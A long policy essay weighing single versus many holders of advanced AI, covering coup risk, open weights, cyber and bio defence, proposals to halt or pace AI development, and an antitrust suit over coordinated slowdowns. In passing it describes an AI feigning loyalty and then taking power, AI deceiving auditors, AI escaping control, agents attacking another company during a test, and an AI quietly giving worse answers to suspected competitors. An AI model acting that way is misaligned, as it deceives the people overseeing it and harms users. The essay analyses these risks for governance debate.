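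One reader of the debate asked people to imagine a three-year-old with an AI that grants every wish. The child would face no difficulty he hadn't asked for, and probably would not grow up to be wise. An adult with unlimited power might stop developing for the same reason. Herd himself accepts that sadists and people without empathy are rare but more common among the powerful than in the general population.

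Herd's argument is most plausible for a ruler who is already secure. But somebody has to win that position first, and Herd agrees that competing for power has usually made people worse. He expects them to recover afterwards, but no historical evidence supports this because nobody has ever been that secure. Caplan is worried by the same security that Herd relies on. If Herd is wrong about the ruler's character, there will be no rivals or successors to correct the mistake.

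Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody build superintelligence for now, or that it follow human values in general rather than the orders of particular people. Herd also thinks people should have wide access to weaker AI until it can threaten humanity's existence. They disagree about which of two bad options to choose if nobody can achieve anything better.

### How likely a coup is

Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" but gives no number. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or more than three a year, though they have become less common since. Almost none took place in mature democracies, which suggests that a coup in the United States is very unlikely. Forethought argues that this record depends on soldiers being able to refuse, so it would be a poor guide to what an army of robots would do.

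A coup also requires several things to go wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes capable enough before good safeguards exist, a 20% chance that a small group then gets control of it, a 20% chance that this group tries to seize power, and a 50% chance that it succeeds. The overall risk is 1%. If the four chances are instead 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, the overall risk is 16%. These numbers are invented, and people who study the subject could defend either set. Even a 1% risk of permanent dictatorship would be high, but it would be a much weaker reason to reject a single project than a 16% risk.

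The chance that a group tries to seize power is perhaps the hardest to estimate. Many leaders who would never plan a coup might still take power if it were easy, especially in an emergency or if they expected a rival to do it first. Forethought hopes that safeguards would prevent most such attempts by denying leaders the opportunity. A determined leader might remove the safeguards, but he would have to do so in front of people who could object.

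### Whether several holders would prevent one

Having several AI developers would help against some kinds of coup more than others.

| How the coup would work | Who could best attempt it | What rival developers would change |
|---|---|---|
| Military robots openly obey one commander | A head of state or senior officer | Little, if every supplier has to accept the same chain of command |
| Military robots have a hidden loyalty | The leader of an AI project | A lot, if they check one another's systems and each supplies part of the army |
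| Someone hacks the robots | Whoever has the best hacking AI | A lot, if defenders have AI that is nearly as good |
| Someone builds a secret army | A company or official with a large technical lead | A lot, if the lead is small |
| A leader dismantles courts and elections from within | A head of state | Something, if opponents can get equally good advice |

Rival companies therefore offer the least protection against a head of state who legally controls the armed forces, a threat that nonplus and Amodei take more seriously than a takeover by a company. Parliaments, courts and officers would have to provide most of the protection. Rival countries might not help either. Amodei describes a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where several powers are too strong to conquer one another but each oppresses its own people.

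Having more developers also puts more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose that each project leader has a 2% chance of trying, and that with a single project an attempt would succeed half the time. The risk of a successful coup is then 1%. With five projects, there would be about five times as many attempts, so each would need less than a 10% chance of success for the total risk to be lower. That seems achievable if the five are close rivals who watch one another. It is less likely if one is far ahead, if they all use software with the same weaknesses, or if their leaders cooperate.

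### Whether attempts to seize power would make loss of control more likely

Some of the steps towards a coup would also make it easier for AI to escape human control. A leader who replaces his researchers with AI, as Reeves did, removes the people most likely to notice a fault in it. If he trains it to deceive auditors for him, he may not notice when it deceives him too. Forethought warns that a plotter might unknowingly use AI that was only pretending to be loyal. In that case, the coup might succeed at first, but the AI would later take power from the new ruler.

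The struggle to become the single holder could also be dangerous. It could give rivals more reason to neglect safety and, as Hadshar points out, lead them to take hostile action against one another. But fear of disloyal AI might deter some plotters, and once one developer had won, it would have no rival to hurry it. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentrating power would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

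This matters most to people who support a single project because they are very worried about losing control of AI. In the earlier example, such a person expected a single project to cut the risk of losing control by ten percentage points and raise the risk of dictatorship by three. If the scramble to control the project first added eight points to the risk of losing control, the net reduction would be only two points. That is less than the three-point rise in the risk of dictatorship, so that person should oppose the project.

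## The argument for many holders and open access

If a small group with very powerful AI could become a catastrophic risk, one remedy is to ensure that no group has much better AI than everyone else. Supporters of wide access, as Altman does, value it partly for the liberty it gives people. They also argue that it improves safety, because a society where millions of people have capable AI will notice threats sooner and survive them better than one that relies on a few guardians.

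### Who the rules would exclude

In 2023 a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for frontier AI, which governments might enforce by licensing developers. Jeremy Howard replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that this would concentrate power without stopping misuse.

Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, compares these general-purpose models to computers. Nobody can make a computer that does everything except send blackmail threats, and he thinks the same is true of a model. To guarantee safety, a government therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a filtered service, such as ChatGPT. Whoever has the full model could also use it to build better ones, which would widen the gap in power between holders and users.

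The gap would also give people a reason to evade the rules. A thief could bribe or blackmail an employee for a copy of the model. A rich company or a government could train its own. Ambitious people could take jobs at a laboratory or on the licensing board, which Howard thinks might become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard's two complaints, that models leak easily and that a few companies will gain lasting dominance, can both be true if leaks mostly reach people with money or criminal connections. A gang might then have the full model while the hospital it attacks has only the filtered service. If leaks were widely available, they should keep a few companies from staying dominant.

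Howard argued that to stop outsiders from training models, governments would have to monitor personal computers, since gamers own the kind of chips used for training and could link their machines over the internet. This part of his argument is weaker now. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Anthropic alone now spends nearly a hundred times that on computing in one quarter, so an outsider is more likely to steal a frontier model, or copy some of its abilities through distillation, than to train one from scratch.

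Howard would regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it. Anyone who did harm with a model would be liable, and anyone who connected one to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. If desktop DNA printers could make dangerous pathogens, governments would secure the printers, which is a much smaller job than restricting all the world's computers. He holds that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Hausenloy and colleagues would disagree, since they want controls on training itself.

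### Defence without a central authority

A society that lets many people have dangerous tools needs good protection against them. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for building that protection without giving more power to a central authority. "D/acc" is his abbreviation for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, by which he means developing technology quickly but favouring inventions that protect over those that destroy.

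Buterin thinks freedom depends on defence being easy. Where defence is hard, he expects people to fight until the strongest takes control, or to accept a protector who stays in charge permanently. He therefore criticises both those who would spread AI widely without building defences and those who would build defences under central control.

He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Scientists identify the virus, and within a day people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks, and any modern medical facility can follow them. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. Without being ordered to, about 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out in two months.

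Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from a less dramatic view of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. In May 2026, they argued in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that relying on keeping a technology from spreading is brittle because the approach depends on a single chokepoint.

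Suppose that keeping a model secret prevents 95% of attacks. Three separate defences that each stop 70% of the attacks reaching them would together stop about 97%. If a thief then published the model, secrecy would no longer prevent any attacks, but the three defences would work as well as before. The 97% figure is too high if an attacker who can beat one defence can usually beat the others.

A government could use both secrecy and resilience. But Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary restrictions on moral as well as practical grounds. In a passage that Stephen Downes, a writer on online learning, quotes on his website, they argue that such restrictions tend to target harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. One reply to the first objection, based on Bostrom's urn,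 is that a civilisation may not survive the first time such a harm occurs.

Resilience also requires far more people to act, since hospitals, software companies and public health agencies would all have to improve. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies. But they warn that governments that do not invest in resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

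The other difficulty is time. Buterin says the best criticism he received was that his defences might take fifty years to build, while AI that matches people might be three years away. His first answer is legal liability, which would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and so give everyone a reason to secure their machines. But he expects any safety law to exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

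If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not switch off only an enemy's chips. So even he would give a small group great power in an emergency, though only the power to stop AI.

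### Finding mistakes in the open

Wide access might also make AI systems themselves safer, because more people could look for their faults. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes safety as a matter of correcting errors. He writes that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He argues that if AI might endanger the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it. Many of them can get access to frontier AI only by joining a secretive company.

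Konwinski gives an example of what can go wrong when one company decides alone. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski is most troubled that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

He would allow some limits on openness. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes it would explore ideas that they overlook.

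Aviation is an imperfect comparison because investigators learned much of what they know from crashes. Error correction works when the first mistakes are survivable and engineers can fix every aircraft afterwards. A research commons could let thousands of people inspect a model without publishing its weights, much as Kokotajlo would let outside researchers test secret models under supervision. Konwinski's argument therefore supports wide inspection more strongly than it supports open weights.

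### Plural AI

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that having many holders of AI is safer in itself, not just a way to find faults. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on one superintelligent system built by trustworthy people, with a "Plural" world, where it depends on billions of people having AI and checking one another. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* makes a related claim, that a balance of power is the foundation of safety.

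Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at three, compares AI to the printing press and the internet, not to nuclear weapons (Naam, 2026, interview in *Plural AI*, published 2 November). He recalls that Pope Alexander VI demanded full control over printing in 1501 because presses could spread evil as well as useful books. Naam says the Pope was right to be afraid for the Church, but not for the world.

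Naam thinks that having several competing companies, even with closed models, is much less risky than having one laboratory, and that open weights add further protection. He would like developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own, which would help most if the systems had different faults.

Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want to centralise AI. He says the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. That history is somewhat more mixed, since several democracies have kept nuclear weapons in very few hands for decades without becoming dictatorships. Naam can reply that guarding a bomb does not require a government to control how its citizens read and think, but controlling AI might.

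Naam said he would change his mind if he really believed an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". An AI that escaped human control and killed people would meet this condition, but an AI that helped a terrorist design a virus might not, because a person would also be involved. It is also hard to see how Naam could come to believe this in time. He wants extremely strong evidence, not just hypotheticals, before anyone centralises AI, and an AI planning to take over would have good reason to hide the evidence.

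### The Open Weights letter

In July 2026 these arguments became part of a lobbying campaign. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to matching the best American models, and reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning businesses from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely.

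The signatories also want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They defend distillation as a normal technique and would use targeted laws against unlawful copying. On safety, they argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

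The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). OpenAI signed later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and so did Google. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic still had not, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout.

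Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers. But OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, so their support is more surprising, though signing did not require them to publish anything.

Amodei replied three days after the letter appeared, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He says he has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release.

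Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, finds this position ambiguous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a model failed Amodei's test because nobody could guard its weights, the test would in effect ban publishing it. The signatories instead want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a developer must show that a model is safe before publishing it, or critics must show that it has done harm.

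Amodei also doubts the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The offence-defence balance may differ from one technology to another.

### A flaw in a program

Suppose a widely used program has 100 hidden flaws, any of which would let a criminal in. Its developers find and fix 95 of them. If the criminal's AI has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five, and the chances are independent, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one.

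The developers do much better if they have the same AI as the criminal. It will tend to find the same flaws for them as for him, so if they use it first, they can fix most of the flaws he would have found. They can then send the fixes to all million offices at almost no extra cost.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), reports that the model found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also benefited from the model. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Mozilla released a version of Firefox with 271 fixes for bugs that Mythos had found, about four times the usual number for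 a whole year.

Less powerful models may be able to do some of the same work. Pranesh, in *Mythos Self-Serving AI Hype*, reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Mythos's published findings with smaller open-weight models. This suggests that secrecy may not keep such abilities from criminals for long and defenders can achieve a lot without the best model. However, a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists.

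Repairs help only if people install them. Browsers usually update themselves, but a hospital may run an old scanner for years. Naam expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run but thinks break-ins will get worse first, because attackers adapt faster. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from better patching.

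Software is therefore a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access at once. Developers benefit most if they get a model before criminals do. A company can arrange this by sharing the model with selected defenders before publishing it. But the company then decides who gets protection, and it may leave out small firms.

### An engineered virus

Suppose that a terrorist uses AI to design a virus and infects 100 people, and that the number of infections doubles every week. If nothing slows the virus, about 400,000 people will have caught it after 12 weeks, and about 1.7 billion after 24. Even if scientists worked out within days how to make a vaccine, they would still have to test it, manufacture it and inject it into people one at a time, and every week of delay would double the damage.

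Amodei fears this asymmetry. He thinks sufficiently capable models might quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. He says it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines. He presents this as a worry that should be tested, not as an established fact.

Alexander finds some comfort in the incompetence of past attackers. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero, and most classic agents such as anthrax and ricin do not scale to mass killing. But those attackers did not have today's AI. His disagreement with Amodei depends on how much a current model would help someone make a virus, and neither cites a measurement of this.

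Some biological defences work without a vaccine. If each infected person would normally infect three others, filtering indoor air might halve that to 1.5. If masks and staying at home then prevented 40% of the remaining infections, the number would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. Buterin's imaginary pandemic ends this way, and the same measures would work against a new virus. But they have to be in place before the attack, and most buildings do not have such filters.

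### Whether defence must hold everywhere

Wide access is safe only if defence works against every serious threat that AI makes easier. If there were five such threats and society had an independent 90% chance of coping with each, it would have a 59% chance of coping with all of them. Success against one threat, such as attacks on browsers, would not make up for failure against another, such as a pandemic. A reader of Naam's post made a similar point by asking him to picture a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

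Restrictions face the same problem, because governments would have to keep every dangerous model away from every dangerous person, year after year, and a single theft might be enough to defeat the restrictions. Governments could instead restrict only the areas where attack is easier, for example by controlling DNA printers while leaving software tools open.

Published weights make such a division difficult, because one general-purpose model can help with both browsers and biological viruses, and removing its refusals may unlock both. Developers would need to leave out the biological abilities or keep them separate. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks may make open weights safer. If such methods fail, whether a model is safe to publish may depend on its most dangerous ability, however useful the rest of it is.

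### Copies nobody can recall

The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) adds that nobody can reliably monitor or patch all the copies. This weakens the comparison with ordinary software, because even if developers study an open model and publish a better version, a criminal can keep the old one.

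Closed models can also be misused. Naam says many current cyberattacks come from people tricking closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards. But a company that discovers such a trick can block it for everyone, whereas the developer of an open model cannot. Restrictions in one country would also leave foreign models in circulation. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models at home would let other countries take the lead in them.

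Alexander answers that society will probably get a warning. Before AI makes bioterrorism a thousand times more effective, it will make it twice as effective, and he expects governments to ban open weights as soon as an attack kills a few people. The ban could stop anyone from publishing a much more dangerous model, though it would not recall the one the attacker used.

The warning might not come in time. If terrorists attempt a biological attack once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance that no attempt happens during that year is about 61%. Alexander acknowledges this risk, but he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and thinks hacking alone would alarm governments enough. He also doubts that open weights will last, and would rather let their supporters try than spend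 political effort on a ban he expects to fail for now.

### Who owns the machines

Letting anyone download a model may still leave most power with those who already have it. Truthout points out that the companies that dominate AI chips and cloud computing, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all signed the letter. Open weights make a model easier to obtain, but they don't give the public any say over the machines it runs on or over how a government or employer uses it on people. An agency could even use an open model to watch people more cheaply.

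This may get worse. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1960s, while AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. Owning last year's model might not help much against a company with a better model and a million times as many chips.

Supporters of open access can answer that concentrated computing power calls for separate remedies. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud market, and recommends the rules governments have long applied to utilities. Governments could require cloud companies to serve all customers on fair terms and make their systems work with competitors', and could split up their businesses if necessary. He compares this approach to the price controls American lawmakers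 imposed when railways carried 90% of the country's coal. Konwinski's research commons would go further by giving independent scientists frontier-scale computing power of their own.

Alexander is less worried about open weights than he was about OpenAI's original plan to be open, because people who download a model today can use it but lack the computing power to improve on it. The concentration of computing power that disappoints supporters of open access is therefore part of why he tolerates open weights. If computing power became cheap enough for thousands of groups to build frontier models, power would be spread much more evenly, but many more groups could also create a system that nobody could control.

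## The argument for slowing or halting, and the charge that it entrenches the leaders

Some people would rather slow or stop the development of the most capable AI than decide who gets it. They reject the assumption, shared by those who argue for few holders and those who argue for many, that somebody should hold it. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a system, it may be almost as dangerous in one guarded data centre as in a thousand offices.

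### The off switch

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, expect AI much more capable than people to escape human control by default, and probably to kill everyone. Developers cannot properly inspect the goals a system acquires in training, and do not know how to even in principle. Barnett and Scher therefore want a worldwide halt to the development and deployment of frontier AI until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue safely, which might take decades.

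They accept that governments are not ready to agree to this. For now they ask for an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Having one would not commit anybody to a halt. If a faulty model copied itself into data centres in six countries, the six governments would already know where the chips were and who could order a shutdown, instead of having to settle this while the model spread. Even a government that considered extinction unlikely might want an off switch for this reason, or to stop terrorists from running a stolen model.

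The halt would rely heavily on controlling chips, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced ones. Companies would also have to protect their weights and methods, because a thief who had them could skip much of the work. Several governments would enforce the halt together. Barnett and Scher do not have a finished design. They list roughly 400 questions for further research, including which chips to monitor and how.

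They also leave open what should follow the halt, though they mention a single international project modelled on CERN as one possibility. The halt would therefore postpone the choice between leaving control with a few holders and spreading it among many, but people might later make it with a much better understanding of the technology.

### Why not win the race instead

Barnett and Scher doubt that a US national project could meet all seven of the challenges they list, but they also worry about what would happen if it did. If the project built superintelligence that "miraculously" did what its makers intended, the United States could crush every competing project and perhaps force other countries to accept its leadership. Countries that expected this would have a reason to race the United States or attack it first.

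They rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule under a halt as medium, the same as under today's lightly regulated competition. The advantage of a halt lies in the other risks, including loss of control, misuse and war, all of which they rate as low.

These ratings are for a halt that works, and Barnett and Scher concede that one would be difficult to implement. A halt that almost worked might be worse than none, because if every developer but one stopped, the one that cheated would have no rival to restrain it, and others might not know what it had built.

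Barnett and Scher considered other ways to avoid both a race and a treaty. They are not convinced by Buterin's plan to build better defences, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. The United States and China could also each keep the other's AI weak by threatening to sabotage it, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. Each country's security would also have to keep terrorists out while still letting the rival government see in.

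### Power over chips and power over AI

An off switch would itself concentrate control. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and hope that careful design and joint enforcement would make this less likely.

The power to switch off chips is still much weaker than the power to use superhuman AI. If an international inspectorate could shut down any large data centre, a corrupt director could take bribes to ignore a secret project, or threaten to cut off the AI that a country's hospitals depend on. But he could not replace soldiers who refused his orders, and governments that stopped obeying him could turn their machines back on. The director of a project with superhuman AI that obeyed only him might not need soldiers or governments.

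The main weakness of a halt is exemptions. Whoever can switch off every data centre except one can decide who alone keeps frontier AI. Buterin's plan for weekly approval of chips avoids this because it allows no exemptions. That rule might be tolerable for a year or two, but over several decades governments would probably want exemptions for medicine or safety research, and somebody would have to grant them.

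Enforcement would also become more intrusive with time. If better methods each year halve the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, one that takes 10,000 chips now would take about ten in a decade, and inspectors would have to watch small offices as well as data centres. Governments could slow this by restricting research into better methods, but then they would control what scientists may study and publish. A five-year halt might therefore require much less power than a fifty-year one, so people who care about liberty have a strong reason to ask how long a halt would need to last.

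### Pacing the frontier

A milder proposal is to keep developing AI, but more slowly. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking governments to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts this pressure when rivals are close together.

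Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

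Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would remove any legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

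In November Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successor. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting a wait of only 14 days on its own. The company has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If competition really does prevent any company from slowing down much alone, even a sincere company would ask more of the law than of itself, though a cynic might hold the difference against Amodei.

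People who want a halt think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, is quoted in Common Dreams as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Approving models one at a time could then give companies a stamp of approval for carrying on as before. Casar and Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence would also pause other advanced AI until Congress had passed comprehensive rules.

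The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants to know whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone. Amodei's best-known objection, that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, would no longer apply. To oppose such a pause, he would have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely, and thezvi finds no explanation for that belief in Amodei's essay. Amodei's answer would show whether he disagrees with Barnett and Scher about the danger or only about what China would do.

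A slowdown can limit the laboratories' power only if it applies inside them, as the rules Amodei proposed in November would. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding those abilities would give the laboratories the kind of exclusive access that Forethought fears.

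### Freezing the ranking

Many of the plan's critics worry less that it is weak than that it would protect the companies proposing it. They fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says that if the whole industry froze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market.

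Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, adds that the leaders would keep their advantages in computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, expects that locked-out rivals would have to sell to a leader or close.

A halt could entrench the leaders even if nobody lied about the danger. Suppose four leading companies stop training new models because they fear a catastrophe. Each can keep selling its existing model without spending billions on a replacement. Customers see the same gap between the leaders and Bellamy's institute every year. The leaders then have a financial reason to continue the freeze after the danger has passed, and they employ many of the experts who would judge whether it has.

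David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, does question their sincerity. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a new body to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects similar waits for models, and points out that the American regulators of drugs and aircraft take years to approve new products. Google could survive a long wait more easily than a start-up with one product.

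Bellamy, Frosst and Sacks are mostly concerned with market competition, which is not the same as a balance of power. Without a freeze, the leading company might pull away from its rivals if AI can speed up its own development. A freeze that left four companies a few months apart would protect their profits, but it would also prevent any of them from gaining an overwhelming lead. Someone who fears tyranny more than high prices might prefer the freeze to an unrestricted race.

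### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other paying users nationwide. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The complaint also cites the July statement as an earlier sign of coordination.

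The plaintiffs accept that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding the pace of development among themselves. Huamani reports that they have no objection to a company slowing down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also have no objection to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption from competition law.

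Amodei had already asked the government in his essay for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss some safety matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Amodei also wrote that companies should voluntarily set standards together because laws take time, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

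The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. That four executives praised the same idea on the same day does not necessarily mean they promised each other anything, and Anthropic says it chose its own delays. But if there was an agreement, good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangered the public. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid this problem and leave the decision to elected representatives.

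### Rules for the leaders only

Supporters of regulation reply that a rule can slow the leaders without slowing everyone else. A post written in Anthropic's voice, reproduced in The Code, cites two California bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, that exempt companies below a certain size. The post also compares good regulation to the courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems, so a rule that applied only to them could exempt thousands of others.

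The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on the rule. The table shows what would happen to a company that is six months behind and otherwise keeps its present pace.

| Rule | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| Everyone stops training | It stays six months behind |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | It catches up in about six months |
| Only the leaders must wait 90 days before each new generation | It catches up after about two generations |
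| Everyone must pass the same costly tests | It may fall further behind, because it has less money |

The charge that slowing AI entrenches the leaders is strongest against a complete freeze or a rule with high fixed costs, and weakest against a speed limit that applies only to the leaders. Such a limit would also bring more companies to the frontier and narrow the gaps between them. That would be good for competition, but it should worry anyone who thinks the risk is lower when fewer companies have frontier AI.

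It is also hard to say who counts as a leader. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model, and that Sacks warned this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. GPT-4 was already over that limit in 2023, which supports his warning.

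No limit based on computing power can both track the danger and permanently exempt small companies. If Congress raised the limit as the leaders built larger models, smaller firms would always be exempt, but a model that could help someone make a virus does not become safer when another company builds a bigger one. A fixed limit tracks the danger better, though still imperfectly, and it will cover more firms each year as training gets cheaper.

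Charlie Bullock of LawAI has almost the opposite complaint about what appears to be the same bill. According to Common Dreams, he calls it the only federal bill Anthropic has supported and says it would override some state laws and bar the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. If he and Sacks are both right, the bill would burden start-ups while doing little to restrain the leaders. Amodei has since written that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Bullock wants Congress to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

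### China and the president

President Trump rejects the call to slow down. He has called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and has written that only China is happy about such fears. But China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, criticized Amodei's plan. It compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global framework that excluded China was "not quite global".

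The objection that China would overtake the United States has some merit. If every American laboratory copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the United States would lose between a tenth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would eliminate the lead, unless China slowed down too.

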